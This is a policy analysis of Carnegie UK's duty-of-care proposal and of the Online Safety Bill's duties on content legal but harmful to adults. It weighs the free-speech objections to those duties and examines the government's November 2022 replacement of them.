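# Carnegie UK and the Online Safety Bill's duties on content legal but harmful to adults

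## What the Bill required for content legal but harmful to adults

The Online Safety Bill, which became the Online Safety Act 2023, was the British government's legislation to regulate social media services and search engines, with the communications regulator, Ofcom, as enforcer. The version before the House of Commons in July 2022 placed duties on the largest social media services concerning "legal but harmful" content, the popular name for content that breaks no criminal law but may cause adults physical or psychological harm. Critics called the duties censorship, and in November 2022 the government announced that it would replace them. Carnegie UK, the charitable foundation that had developed the model behind the Bill, thought some of the critics had misread the text.

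### Carnegie UK and the duty of care

The industrialist Andrew Carnegie set up Carnegie UK in 1913 to improve the well-being of the people of Great Britain and Ireland. Its work on social media began in early 2018, when Lorna Woods and William Perrin offered to write for it, unpaid, about how government might reduce online harm. Woods was professor of internet law at the University of Essex. Perrin was a trustee of the foundation and a former civil servant who had been a driving force behind creating Ofcom. Maeve Walsh, a Carnegie associate, joined them that autumn. *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) combined the resulting blog posts into a single proposal, shortly before the government published a white paper on the same subject.

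They proposed a statutory duty of care. Companies would have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harms from the use of their services, and a regulator would check that they did. They modelled the duty on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to deal with the hazards of their own workplaces without Parliament trying to list every one. Perrin, writing in the Law Gazette, compared a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park. Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, from late 2019, also borrowed the Act's wording. Operators would owe the duty "so far as is reasonably practicable", and their risk assessments would have to be "suitable and sufficient", a phrase the government's drafters later used.

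Woods and Perrin argued for regulating systems rather than individual posts because what happens on a service follows from the company's decisions about its terms, its software and its spending on enforcement. The same unpleasant post may reach forty people on one service and four million on another because the services are designed differently. Carnegie UK's *Tackling Online Harm and the Online Safety Bill* gives the recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, as an example of where harm can arise. Overseeing systems gives a regulator more options than ruling on posts, where it can order little except removal. It can ask whether a company has looked for the risk and responded sensibly, such as with a warning at the point of entry, better filters, or some friction to slow down a quarrel. In September 2021, Carnegie UK told the parliamentary committee examining the draft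 Bill that this approach could leave more content online while reducing the damage it did. Under the 2019 proposal, individuals could not complain to the regulator, whose role was to deal with systemic failures.

The government's Bill only partly followed this approach, because it sorted its duties by type of content. In the same evidence, Carnegie UK objected to that and asked for one general duty of care above the rest. It also thought the draft protected adults weakly, since a service had only to state how it "dealt with" harmful material, and a company can deal with a problem by deciding to ignore it. The Bill never included the general duty, and in 2022 Carnegie UK defended provisions whose earlier version it had criticised for requiring too little of services.

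### What counted as harmful

Clause numbers here refer to the July 2022 text of UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*, as amended in committee. Under clause 54(3), content was harmful to adults if the Secretary of State had designated its type in regulations, which made it "priority content", or if it was of a kind that posed a "material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of adults" across the United Kingdom. Content that met only the second condition was "non-designated content".

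Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2022), in *Online Safety Bill and the “harmful but legal” debate*, called the general definition a triple test and thought it far from a low bar. In ordinary English the three parts come to something like this:

- **Material risk.** There has to be a real prospect of harm, not a remote or speculative one.
- **Significant harm.** The harm has to be serious if it comes.
- **Appreciable number.** It has to threaten more than a few unusually sensitive people.

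These are interpretations, since the Bill's index of defined terms has no entry for "material", "significant" or "appreciable". Ofcom and eventually the courts would have had to work out where each threshold lay. The words "of a kind" mean that the test applies to a class of content, so a particular post need not endanger many people if posts of that kind do.

Clause 190 defined harm as "physical or psychological harm". Woods and colleagues took this to exclude emotional harm and hurt feelings. That was much narrower than the 2019 proposal, which listed emotional harm, economic harm and harm to democracy. In other respects the clause was broad. Harm could come from what a post contains, from the fact that it spreads, or from the way it spreads, as when many people send the same message to one person. The clause also covered indirect harm, where content led people to injure themselves or harm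 somebody else. Clause 54 excluded illegal content from the general definition because other duties dealt with it. It also excluded risks that flowed from a post's financial impact or from faulty goods and services.

The Secretary of State did not have a free hand with the priority list. Clause 55 allowed her to designate a type of content only if she considered that it met the same triple test, and only after consulting Ofcom, which then had to review the regulations at least every three years. She had designated nothing by July 2022. But Nadine Dorries (2022), then Culture Secretary, published an indicative list for adults on 7 July:

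- online abuse and harassment, though not "mere disagreement with another's point of view";
- real or manufactured intimate images circulated without the subject's consent;
- content promoting self-harm;
- content promoting eating disorders;
- legal suicide content;
- demonstrably false and harmful health content, such as advice to drink bleach as a cure for cancer, including some vaccine misinformation but not genuine debate.

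Woods and colleagues wrote that the government also meant to include extremist material short of terrorism. The list does not include such material, although Dorries warned that it might not be exhaustive.

### What services had to do about it

The duties in clauses 12 to 14 applied only to Category 1 services, the user-to-user services that the Bill regulated most heavily, chiefly because of their size and functions. Search engines and smaller platforms had no comparable duties concerning adults.

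Clause 12 set out the first duty, which required a Category 1 provider to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks that priority content posed to its adult users, keep it up to date, and do another before any significant change to the service's design or operation. For each kind of priority content, the provider had to assess how likely adults were to come across it, given the service's algorithms and how easily, quickly and widely content could spread. It also had to consider which functions increased the risk of harm, whether some groups suffered more than others, and how the business model affected that risk. This part of the adult regime looks most like Carnegie UK's original idea. The assessment did not extend to non-designated content.

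Clause 13 then imposed four obligations, by Woods and colleagues' count. The provider had to summarise the findings of its risk assessment in its terms of service, including the level of risk and the severity of the possible harm. The terms also had to explain how the provider responded to priority content and specify any decision to take it down, restrict access to it, limit its promotion or actively recommend it. The provider had to apply those terms consistently, though Woods and colleagues wondered whether consistently poor enforcement would satisfy this duty. Finally, it had to tell Ofcom the kinds and amount of any non-designated harmful content it became aware of on the service.

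The summary had to cover only priority content, though Woods and colleagues describe it as covering all content harmful to adults. It reported the clause 12 assessment, which was limited to priority content. The notice to Ofcom was therefore the only clause 13 duty on non-designated content. Clauses 17 and 18 required Category 1 services to let people report and complain about any content harmful to adults, designated or not, but neither clause required services to remove what people complained about.

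Clause 14 required providers to offer all adult users empowerment tools, so far as was proportionate. These optional features had to make priority content less likely to appear or warn users that it was harmful. The clause did not give users the same control over non-designated content, which Woods and colleagues found notable because such content is by definition harmful at quite a high level. Providers also had to offer a separate feature that let adults filter out users who had not verified their identity, whatever those users posted.

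Most of these duties depended on the risk assessment required by clause 12, though the identity filter could have worked without it. Providers had to summarise the assessment's findings, and the explanation in their terms of service had to address the risks it identified. The findings also helped determine which tools were proportionate.

To balance the safety duties, clause 19 required every service to have regard to freedom of expression within the law when choosing its safety measures. It also required Category 1 services to assess the effect of those measures on their users' speech and publish the assessment.

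### The option of doing nothing

None of the clauses on adults required a service to remove legal content, though the June print did not say so explicitly. Clause 13 listed four ways of treating priority content, from taking it down to promoting it, but did not include leaving it alone. A provider had to specify a treatment only if it meant to use one of the four. A provider that used none still had to explain its response to the risks. According to Woods and colleagues, government amendment 71, made at Report stage, when the whole House considers changes to a bill, made clear that platforms could choose to do nothing even about priority content. Dorries had likewise said that a platform could state that it allowed such content freely, or even that it would recommend it.

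Woods (2022) explained in *The Online Safety Bill* that providers had to take proportionate measures to mitigate and manage the risks from illegal content and content harmful to children. The corresponding duty for content legal but harmful to adults was only to summarise a risk assessment.

| | Illegal content | Content harmful to children | Content harmful to adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owed the duties | All regulated user-to-user services | Services that children were likely to access | Category 1 services only |
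| Risk assessment | All illegal content (clause 8) | Designated and non-designated content (clause 10) | Priority content only (clause 12) |
| Main duty | Reduce the risk; take content down swiftly once aware of it | Reduce the risk; use systems designed to keep the worst content from all children | Disclose the risk and the policy; apply the policy consistently; offer tools |
| Could the service leave content up for adults? | No, once aware of it | Yes, if it was legal | Yes, and it could promote it |

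### An insult and a self-harm post

A user might reply to a minister's post by calling the minister a lying coward who ought to be ashamed. The nearest entry on the indicative list is online abuse and harassment. The reply would very probably fail the triple test, because rude replies to politicians are unlikely to pose a material risk of significant psychological harm to an appreciable number of adults, and hurt feelings do not count as such harm. The exception for mere disagreement does not quite settle the question, because an insult is more than disagreement.

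If several hundred accounts sent the minister the same words every day for a month, the messages would begin to look like harassment, and Clause 190 expressly took repetition into account. The Bill did not fix the point between the two cases at which an insult becomes abuse. The service would have had to decide, because the consistency duty applied to whatever the provider "reasonably considers" to be priority content. It could have left the messages up if its terms said that it left abuse of politicians alone, but if they promised removal, it would have had to remove them and do the same for everyone. So the duties could lead to the removal of legal speech, but only where the company had already chosen that policy.

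A post that urges adults to cut themselves, and describes how, is much easier to classify. Encouraging suicide was already a crime in England and Wales, but as a speaker noted in the committee debate of June 2022, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (Tenth sitting) Debate* (2022), the Bill contained no offence of encouraging self-harm. Assuming the post was legal, it fell within a category named on the indicative list, and clause 190 covered content that leads people to hurt themselves. A Category 1 service would have had to assess how readily its algorithms showed such posts to adults, publish a summary of that assessment, state its policy, and offer a filter or a warning, but it could then have left the post up.

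The adult duties did not apply to a small forum. If children were likely to use the forum, it would have had to use proportionate systems to keep them from seeing the post, and to let their parents report it, but it had no duty to assess or disclose the risk that the post posed to adults. The same gap existed for legal suicide content. An MP quoted in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate* pressed for an amendment to cover smaller sites, and cited 151 patients who died by suicide between 2011 and 2015 and were known to have visited websites that encouraged suicide or shared methods. Of these, 82% were over 25.

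## The free-speech objections and Carnegie UK's replies

Carnegie UK defended the adult safety duties in November 2022 but had never thought them adequate. In March 2022, when the government introduced the Bill, Woods, writing for the foundation, called it weak on harms to adults. The priority list was left to later regulations, although ministers had had three years since the white paper to decide what belonged on it. The duties covered only Category 1 services, although smaller services were not necessarily safer. Services did not have to act to protect users from non-designated content, even though it was harmful by definition. Woods also doubted that the "appreciable number" threshold would protect small minorities.

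In November, Woods and colleagues still called the requirements "quite minimal", but what had been a complaint in March was now a defence against the charge of censorship. They compared clause 13 to a "buyer beware" notice, by which a company tells its customers that harmful material is present and what it plans to do about it. The two positions are consistent, since a duty that requires little of companies also poses little threat to speech. But they left Carnegie UK unable to claim that the duties would achieve much.

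### Did the Bill order companies to remove legal speech?

Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, warned in *A Legal Analysis of the Impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2022) that the bill would create a duty to "proactively censor" content that might cause harm. Computer Weekly had similarly described the 2021 draft as a legal obligation to find and remove harmful content, whether or not it was illegal. Matthew Lesh, head of research at the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, said in its *Response to Joint Committee on Draft Online Safety Bill report* that clause 11 of the draft, the forerunner of clause 13, would have given extraordinarily broad powers to censor.

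The premises of this objection were true. The Bill defined a class of legal content as harmful to adults and placed duties on companies concerning it, and Ofcom could fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaching those duties. But this does not mean a company had to take the content down, unless its own terms promised to. Index on Censorship's report reprints clause 13 among its proposed amendments. The reprinted text includes the option of "recommending or promoting the content", which is hard to reconcile with a duty to censor it.

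The report came out in May 2022, two months before amendment 71 spelled out the option of doing nothing, which excuses some of the misreading. But the 2021 draft did not require removal either. Carnegie UK had complained about this in its *Evidence to Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). Lesh later conceded in a Spectator article, quoted by Woods and colleagues, that platforms could technically have done nothing, although he still thought the impetus was towards more removal.

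The objection does not accurately describe any of the three versions of the Bill, but the worry behind it had a respectable origin. In *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*, Woods (2019) had herself objected that the government's white paper leaned too heavily towards notice and takedown, in which a service removes items after somebody reports them.

### Would fear of fines have led to the same result?

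The Conservative MP David Davis wrote *Does Nadine Dorries understand her Online Safety Bill?* during his party's leadership contest in the summer of 2022, when the Bill was in its later stages in the Commons. He granted that the Bill imposed no sweeping bans, but saw a danger in "subtle pressures". Companies would have to write and enforce a policy on legal but harmful content, and he thought many were already inclined to police controversial ideas. He argued that the duty to "have regard to" free expression was far weaker than the opposing duties, so companies would err on the side of censorship for fear of being punished if they censored too little.

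Gavin Millar QC, a media barrister whose legal opinion makes up most of the Index on Censorship report, argued that the Bill would put further pressure on companies by treating them as complying with a duty if they followed the measures in Ofcom's code of practice. This would give them a strong reason to do whatever the code recommended. A company would also need only to "reasonably consider" that a post was harmful before acting against it.

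Clause 13 contradicts part of this objection. Ofcom could have penalised a service for a poor risk assessment, an unclear policy or a failure to apply the policy, but not for leaving up legal content that its terms allowed.

However, most large services already have rules against harassment or the promotion of self-harm, and for them the consistency duty made leaving a doubtful post up riskier than removing it. Suppose a service bans abuse and its moderators are unsure about a thousand posts. Every abusive post they leave up is possible evidence of inconsistent enforcement. Wrongly removing a post that was merely rude would not obviously put the service in breach of clause 13, and the post's author would have to rely on the complaints procedure and the weaker protection of clause 19. The service could reduce its risk by removing more posts. It could also do so by promising less, a possibility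 Davis does not consider.

Carnegie UK replied that removal is only one of many tools. Its 2021 evidence quoted a list of alternatives from the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, including labels, limits on how far a post can spread, and stopping its author from earning money from it. Carnegie UK Trust's *The Carnegie Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*, which Woods wrote in December 2019, explains that such measures intrude less on speech because they mostly apply whatever the speaker's point of view and leave the speech available. A user who loses the retweet button can still copy and paste, and one prompted to reconsider a comment can still post it. Woods argued that freedom of speech does not include a right to maximum reach. She cited a *Wired* report that YouTube had halved American views of videos containing misinformation by changing what its algorithm promoted.

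This defends Carnegie UK's model better than it defends the Bill. In March 2022 Woods thought the drafting still pushed services towards dealing with content rather than systems, and she called the list of treatments in clause 13 very limited. The duties on illegal content and on children expressly extended to a service's design and operation, but the adult duty did not. She added that a firmer focus on systems would reassure people worried about free speech, and so conceded that they had some reason to worry.

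As evidence that moderation goes wrong, Millar pointed out that platforms already restrict material on women's health and LGBTQ sexual health, and restrict posts in Arabic or Urdu more than posts in English. This suggests which users would be harmed if companies removed more content, but not that a disclosure duty would make companies remove more. Index on Censorship feared that Mumsnet, a forum for parents, might have to close conversations in which women seek support after sexual abuse. The adult duties would have applied to Mumsnet only if it were a Category 1 service, and it could then have kept the conversations open by stating in its terms that it allowed them.

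Davis was predicting how companies would respond to incentives, and nobody can confirm or refute that prediction from the Bill's wording. Figures on removals before and after the duties began might have shown whether the prediction was right, but the duties never took effect.

### Vagueness and Article 10

Millar's opinion goes further than Davis, because he thought that the Bill would breach the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information. A state may restrict that freedom, but the restriction must rest on a law precise enough for people to foresee its effects, pursue a legitimate aim such as protecting health or the rights of others, and be necessary in a democratic society. Millar was considering the Bill as it stood in May 2022, before amendment 71 and before Dorries published her indicative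 list. His argument, as it bears on content harmful to adults, has four steps:

1. When companies restrict speech because of duties that a statute places on them, the state is interfering with that speech, even if the company also has a contract with the user.
2. The Bill's test of harm is too vague to meet the requirement of precision.
3. Whether a restriction is necessary depends on the facts of each case, and neither software nor a company's staff can judge that properly across huge numbers of posts.
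4. The Bill does not require companies to apply the Article 10 criteria at all.

The first step is persuasive for illegal content, which companies had to take down, but much less so for content harmful to adults. Carnegie UK Trust's 2019 paper distinguishes between what the state does, what private companies do because the state requires it, and what they do voluntarily. Woods thought that the state might not be responsible for companies' choices if the duty of care left them a wide choice of measures. But she admitted that the line is hard to draw once the state requires some action, and that much would depend on the regulator's codes. Amendment 71 strengthened her argument, since it is difficult to blame the state for a removal that the law expressly leaves to the company. Millar's summary of clause 13 mentions taking content down, restricting access to it and limiting its promotion, but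 omits the option of promoting it.

Millar had a better case on vagueness, because informed readers disagreed about how high the Bill's thresholds were. He called the risk threshold "extremely low", while Woods and colleagues thought the same words set a high bar, and the Bill did not settle the question. Millar was wrong to assume that harm from speech cannot be physical, because the July text covered self-injury. But the Bill left "psychological harm" undefined, which had also concerned Carnegie UK. In 2021 it warned that courts might borrow the standard of negligence law, where claimants tend to need a recognised psychiatric condition, and that such a high bar would greatly limit the regime. It wanted Ofcom to publish a paper on the thresholds.

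The uncertainty was greatest for non-designated content, which only the general test defined, but it mattered least there because services had to do little more than notify Ofcom. For priority content, the regulations would have named categories. Millar doubted that these would be much more precise. The list that Dorries published two months later only partly supports him, since it includes "intimate images circulated without consent", which is fairly clear, as well as "online abuse", which is not.

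Trengove, Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *A critical review of the Online Safety Bill*, also found the standard worryingly broad. But the test they quoted, about the effect of content on an adult of "ordinary sensibilities", came from the 2021 draft. The Bill had dropped that wording by the time their article appeared in June 2022.

A shorter version of the complaint reached the newspapers in July 2022, when Kemi Badenoch, then a candidate for the Conservative leadership, welcomed a delay to the Bill and said that Parliament should not be "legislating for hurt feelings". Dorries asked her which part of the Bill did so, as The Independent's *Nadine Dorries in spat with Kemi Badenoch* reported, and Labour's Lucy Powell told Badenoch that she obviously had no idea how the Bill would work. The text of the Bill supported Dorries, because its definition of harm did not include hurt feelings. Badenoch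 might have replied with Davis's prediction that a nervous moderator would apply the definition less carefully, but that prediction doesn't change what the Bill covered.

On who could make such judgements, Carnegie UK answered that regulators and media companies already do. British broadcasting rules prohibit harmful material without listing all of it. Ofcom supplies the detail from its research, and broadcasters judge their own compliance. The courts had accepted this arrangement when the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, unsuccessfully challenged Ofcom's decisions on Covid-19. In November 2022 Woods and colleagues added that the kinds of material on the indicative list do not appear on television, on radio or in most newspapers. Social media would still have been more lightly regulated than any of these.

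The comparison with broadcasting shows that a democracy may sometimes regulate speech that is harmful but legal. Article 10 itself allows states to license broadcasters. The comparison is a weaker answer to Millar's practical point, because a broadcaster has editors who can check a programme before it airs, whereas a social network sorts the posts of millions of private individuals, largely by software. Ofcom would have overseen the system rather than individual posts, but the company would still have had to decide, through staff or software, which posts counted as priority content.

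### Criminal law or a stronger duty

Parliamentary committees that examined the 2021 draft wanted to change its treatment of legal content in different directions. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which reported first, in July 2021, said the government's plan threatened free speech and would not work (UK Parliament, *Threat to free speech from planned 'legal but harmful' online content regulation*, 2021). It argued that Parliament should criminalise any type of content that was harmful enough. For content that was merely objectionable, it preferred to regulate the design of platforms, increase competition between them and teach people to behave better online. A year later, Davis similarly said he would make it an offence to share content encouraging children to harm themselves.

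Criminal offences would have been more precise than the general test of harm, and Parliament would have debated each one, but they are a harsher way to deal with speech than a duty to disclose risks. Carnegie UK objected that relying on criminal law leaves victims to pursue complaints and the public to pay for police and courts, while the company that spread the material bears little of the cost. It also thought that criminal law deals with individual acts and so misses harm that builds up across many of them. The Lords committee had cited the racist abuse of England footballers as something to criminalise. Carnegie UK used the same case to show that a single monkey or banana emoji might not amount to a crime, though thousands of them do great damage. The Lords committee and Carnegie UK were still close on design, since both wanted to regulate how platforms work and thought the draft had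 gone about it badly.

The Joint Committee on the draft Bill, made up of MPs and peers, recommended in December 2021 that the government replace clause 11 with a stricter duty. Services would have had to identify and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks from a list of harms, with a binding code from Ofcom. The list included abuse based on protected characteristics, content promoting self-harm or eating disorders, and disinformation likely to endanger public health. The committee wanted to tie its definitions of these harms to existing areas of law or to recognised grounds for limiting free expression. Kinsella (2022), who analysed the report for the campaign group Clean Up the Internet, quoted its description of the new duty as "narrower, but stronger".

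The Joint Committee's proposal would have answered some of Millar's complaint about vagueness, but it would also have imposed a real obligation to reduce the risk from legal content. The UK government rejected it in March 2022 because it could undermine protections for free expression. Instead, the government confined the policy duties to priority harms, clarified what terms of service must cover and added user empowerment tools. The duties that critics attacked as censorship in 2022 were milder than those the Joint Committee had proposed. The House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee had meanwhile found the draft too weak. Its *Illegal and harmful content could evade new online safety law, warn MPs* called for action on some technically legal material, including parts of child abuse sequences.

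### The power of ministers

Both Davis and Index on Censorship feared what a future Culture Secretary might do. Index on Censorship imagined a homophobic minister using regulations to censor LGBTQ+ content within days. The powers at issue were to designate priority content and, under clause 40, to make Ofcom rewrite its draft codes "for reasons of public policy".

The minister's power to designate content as harmful was less dangerous than the example suggests. Index on Censorship assumed that Parliament would have to vote regulations down to stop them, but Woods had noted in March that the Bill now mainly required a vote in favour. Clause 55 also limited what the minister could designate, and designation would not have forced companies to remove content. Still, the minister could decide for herself whether content met the test of harm, and she could ignore Ofcom's advice. Parliament would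 have had less freedom to examine the substance of the regulations than it has with a bill. Officially labelling content "harmful" might also have put pressure on companies to remove it, even without an order to do so.

Carnegie UK largely agreed with the critics here. It wanted the initial priority list in the Bill itself, where Parliament could debate it, and later additions to start from Ofcom's research. In 2021 it called the draft's powers to direct and guide Ofcom "simply egregious". It also told the Joint Committee that the draft posed no threat to free expression as long as Parliament removed the minister's power to direct Ofcom. The March 2022 Bill kept that power with slightly different wording, and Woods could not see what practical difference the wording made. Carnegie UK's assurance about free speech therefore depended on a condition the government had not met. The November article,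 which focuses on the adult duties, does not mention this condition.

### Speech that silences other people

Carnegie UK also argued that people who suffer abuse, or who see others like them suffer it, often stop speaking, and that a rule protecting only the abuser's post ignores this loss of free expression. In its 2021 evidence, it cited reports on the intimidation of politicians and on women's participation in public life in Northern Ireland. In March 2022 Woods objected that, under clause 19, Category 1 services were to consider the rights of their users but not those of a victim of racist or sexual abuse who did not use the service.

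The Convention gives this some support. Article 8, on private life, covers psychological integrity, and British courts give neither Article 8 nor Article 10 automatic priority. States sometimes have a positive duty to protect people from abuse by others. But Carnegie UK Trust's 2019 paper acknowledges that some of the case law suggests this duty protects particular individuals rather than groups at risk, and that the European Court of Human Rights had not developed the idea that discrimination silences people. Woods, assessing Carnegie UK's proposal well before the government published a Bill, concluded that a duty of care could be justified, depending on its context and safeguards.

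The argument shows that there are free-speech reasons both for and against the adult duties. It does not show that the duties would have helped the people whom abuse had silenced. The duties required little of services, which was a defence against the charge of censorship but also a reason to doubt that they would have helped. Filters might have spared a target the sight of some abuse, though other users would still have seen it. A Category 1 service could have published a finding that harassment was driving women off the platform, announced that it would leave the harassment up, and still complied with clause 13.

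## The November 2022 replacement and Carnegie UK's objections to it

The Online Safety Bill stalled in July 2022, and Britain changed prime minister twice before ministers returned to it. On 28 November the new Culture Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced that the government would replace the adult safety duties with what it called a "triple shield". She gave Parliament the details in a written statement the next day. On 30 November her junior minister, Paul Scully, published draft amendments. He explained in his *2022 Statement on Government Amendments to the Online Safety Bill* that MPs had already debated most of the affected clauses, so the government would have to send them back to a committee.

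On 13 December the committee voted nine to six to delete clause 12, which contained the adult risk assessment, and by the same margin to delete clause 13, which required companies to disclose the risks and their policies. The transcript is in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (First sitting)* (2022). The whole House confirmed the changes in January 2023.

### Donelan's reasons

The UK government's main argument, made in *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*, was that the adult duties might lead companies to take down legitimate posts to avoid sanctions. In the same document, ministers objected that the Bill created a "quasi-legal category" of speech, and that future governments could use it to influence how private companies treated lawful opinions. Donelan told the Commons on 5 December that she feared "sweeping take-downs" (Parallel Parliament, 2022).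 In her *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill*, she added the moral objection that it was wrong to censor online what people may legally say in person.

David Davis had predicted over-removal in the summer, and the government offered no new evidence for it. The objection to a quasi-legal category doesn't depend on a prediction, because someone may reasonably think that a government should not list lawful speech as harmful, whatever companies then do about it. But the replacement contained a list too. The government said that the Bill would "no longer define specific types of legal content that companies must address". The American think tank Brookings called this misleading in *U.K. government purges "legal but harmful" provisions from its revised Online Safety Bill*, because companies would still have to offer tools for kinds of legal content that the Bill named. Donelan's amendments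 did more to address the worry about future governments, because they abolished the minister's power to designate content as harmful to adults and put the new list in the Bill itself.

She was wrong to tell MPs that users could "run out of road" under the old scheme and would have to put up with abuse or leave the platform. Clause 14 already required the largest services to offer tools for avoiding such material.

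Much of the press reported that Donelan had dropped a duty to remove legal posts. BBC News' *Online safety bill plan to make big tech remove harmful content axed* (2022) described measures that "would have forced" platforms to take them down. Two days later, Woods pointed out that such headlines were wrong, because the Bill had never required removal. The Conservative MP Damian Collins, who had chaired the Joint Committee on the draft Bill, said the same in the December committee, although he supported deleting the clauses. Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party then asked why the government saw any risk to free speech if the Bill didn't require removal. Ministers could have answered that they worried the Bill would give platforms an incentive to remove legal posts even without requiring it, but Donelan's talk of censorship had blurred that difference.

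### What changed

The triple shield consisted of the existing duties on illegal content, a new pair of duties on terms of service, and revised user empowerment tools.

| | July 2022 text | After the December amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Adult risk assessment | Category 1 services had to assess the risks of priority content | Removed |
| Published summary | Category 1 services had to put the findings in their terms | Removed |
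| Category of content harmful to adults | A general test of harm, plus types the minister designated | Removed |
| Illegal-content duties | Applied to all regulated services | Kept |
| Filter for unverified users | Category 1 services had to offer one | Kept |
| User empowerment tools | Covered priority content | Altered: cover a fixed list, and must be effective and easy to access |
| Choice of Category 1 services | Took account of harm to adults | Altered: based on influence over public discourse |
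| Terms-of-service duties | Consistent enforcement for priority content only | Added: consistent enforcement of all rules restricting legal content, and no restrictions outside those rules or the law |
| Fixed content list | None | Added: suicide, self-injury, eating disorders, and abuse or hatred based on listed characteristics |

Scully explained the change to Category 1 in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (Third sitting)* (2022). He said it made no sense to select these services by reference to harm once they had no duties on harmful content.

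The characteristics on the new list are race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and gender reassignment. Nadine Dorries's indicative list of July had covered online abuse in general. Under the new list, the tools would no longer have to deal with a campaign of insults against a politician that involved none of these characteristics. Adults gained protection in other respects, because the government promised to make it a crime to encourage serious self-harm or to share intimate images without consent. Both had been on the July list, but once they were illegal, companies would have to remove such content.

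The new terms-of-service duties required a Category 1 service to have systems ensuring that it removed or restricted posts, or banned users, only where its terms or the law allowed. It also had to apply consistently any restrictions its terms promised. Users could report breaches and complain about wrongful removals, and Ofcom would oversee the systems rather than individual decisions. These duties corrected the old clause 13's bias towards removing doubtful posts, since a service could now be in breach for removing too much as well as too little.

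In its written evidence to the December committee, Carnegie UK said it expected the largest companies to put more effort into enforcing their terms. It also noted that the duties concerned the quality of a company's systems and did not make the company liable for a single wrong decision. Woods told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 6 December that enforcement of terms would be "a very helpful step forward" and that the user tools were good in principle (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2022).

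### The missing risk assessment

Most of Carnegie UK's objections to the new scheme stem from the deletion of clause 12. In December, Carnegie UK called the decision regrettable and asked the government to put its reasons on record, having found none in the announcement or the written statements. Scully gave a reason on 13 December, saying that the government should not define legal content as harmful and then make platforms assess it, because this might encourage them to remove it. Carnegie UK's February 2023 analysis therefore overstated the point when it complained again that ministers had not explained the change.

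Scully's explanation was thin because he did not say how assessing a risk would lead a company to delete posts. It also fits badly with the rest of the scheme, which still named kinds of legal content and required companies to act on them. The government could have kept a risk assessment for just those kinds.

Carnegie UK reasoned that in a risk-based regime, a company first assesses what harm occurs, whom it affects and how badly. Only then can the company or the regulator choose a suitable remedy. Without that assessment, Carnegie UK thought they would fall back on the "blunt tool" of taking content down. Ofcom would also have learned about new harms from the assessments before anyone thought of adding them to a list.

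Under the amendments, the tools had to be effective, and what counted as proportionate depended partly on how likely adults were to come across the content. A company could hardly judge either without estimating how much of the content it carried, so the amendments seemed to depend on companies making some assessment. Carnegie UK concluded that risk assessment had gone from "explicit and public to implicit and private", if it survived at all. As a partial substitute, it proposed that Ofcom include an assessment of unmitigated threats in its annual report.

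The loss of the published summary was hard to reconcile with Donelan's promise that users could make informed choices about which services to use. The same package required the largest platforms to publish summaries of their risk assessments for illegal content and for children, so that parents could understand the dangers. If parents need that information, adults choosing services for themselves presumably do too. However, the adult summary would have appeared in the terms of service, which, as Blackman told the committee, adults do not read. Researchers, journalists and campaigners would probably have used it more than ordinary users.

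### Terms of service with no minimum

Companies could write whatever terms they liked for adults, and those terms did not have to mention suicide, eating disorders or anything else on the government's list. Carnegie UK reported two opposite predictions. A former social media executive expected terms to become longer and more "lawyered", presumably because companies would want to reserve every restriction they might need. This might discourage them from using milder measures than removal, since those could count as restrictions too. Others expected companies to shorten their terms, because they could not break promises they had not made. Carnegie UK did not claim to know which would happen, but complained that the government had produced no modelling and "no evidence either way".

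Woods gave the Lords committee two examples of companies changing their rules to suit themselves. Twitter had dropped parts of its policies in the preceding weeks, and Facebook had withdrawn a policy on slave trading in the Middle East because it affected profits. Labour's Alex Davies-Jones said that Twitter had suspended at least 11,000 accounts under its Covid-19 policy before it stopped enforcing the policy in late November. Neither company was yet subject to the new duties, so these cases show how easily a company can abandon a rule, but not that the duties would make it more likely to do so.

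Scully replied that advertisers would avoid a platform that stopped prohibiting racist abuse, and he pointed to the money Elon Musk had lost since buying Twitter. The example weakens his argument, because the prospect of losing advertisers had not stopped Musk. The old clause 13 had also rewarded companies for promising less, but it would have required them to explain their response to each kind of priority content and publish the risks alongside it, which might have embarrassed them into promising more.

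### The fixed list and the off switch

Carnegie UK conceded that the government had produced "not a particularly bad list". It objected that ministers had written the list without the information Ofcom could have obtained from companies, and that the list was static in a field where harms change quickly. Carnegie UK had asked for a list in the Bill, but one that Ofcom's research would help to update. Some of the wording was also unclear. Carnegie UK asked whether "eating disorder" meant only a condition a doctor would diagnose or a wider range of disordered eating.

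The list left out harmful health content, which Dorries had included in July. It also left out climate disinformation and extremism short of terrorism. Labour moved an amendment to add all three and lost by eight votes to six. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, Scully said that a category of content "harmful to health" would cover an unmanageable volume of posts and might include useful medical advice. That was a fair objection to Labour's wording, but the July list had used a much narrower phrase, "demonstrably false". On climate change, he did not want companies to decide what was true. He thought that the categories of abuse and hatred would already cover most extremism.

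Labour's Kim Leadbeater, whose MP sister was murdered by a far-right extremist, disagreed with him about extremism. She described how recruiters post a mild comment in an ordinary Facebook group, see who responds, and draw those people towards smaller and more private sites. The government's categories would probably miss the first comment, and a category of "hateful extremism" might also miss it.

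Carnegie UK also wanted services to switch the tools on by default. Its argument had three parts:

- A person in crisis, such as someone with suicidal thoughts, may be in no state to find a filter and turn it on.
- Other people may have to look at the content before they can block it.
- A rational adult who can find the tool to switch it on can switch it off just as easily.

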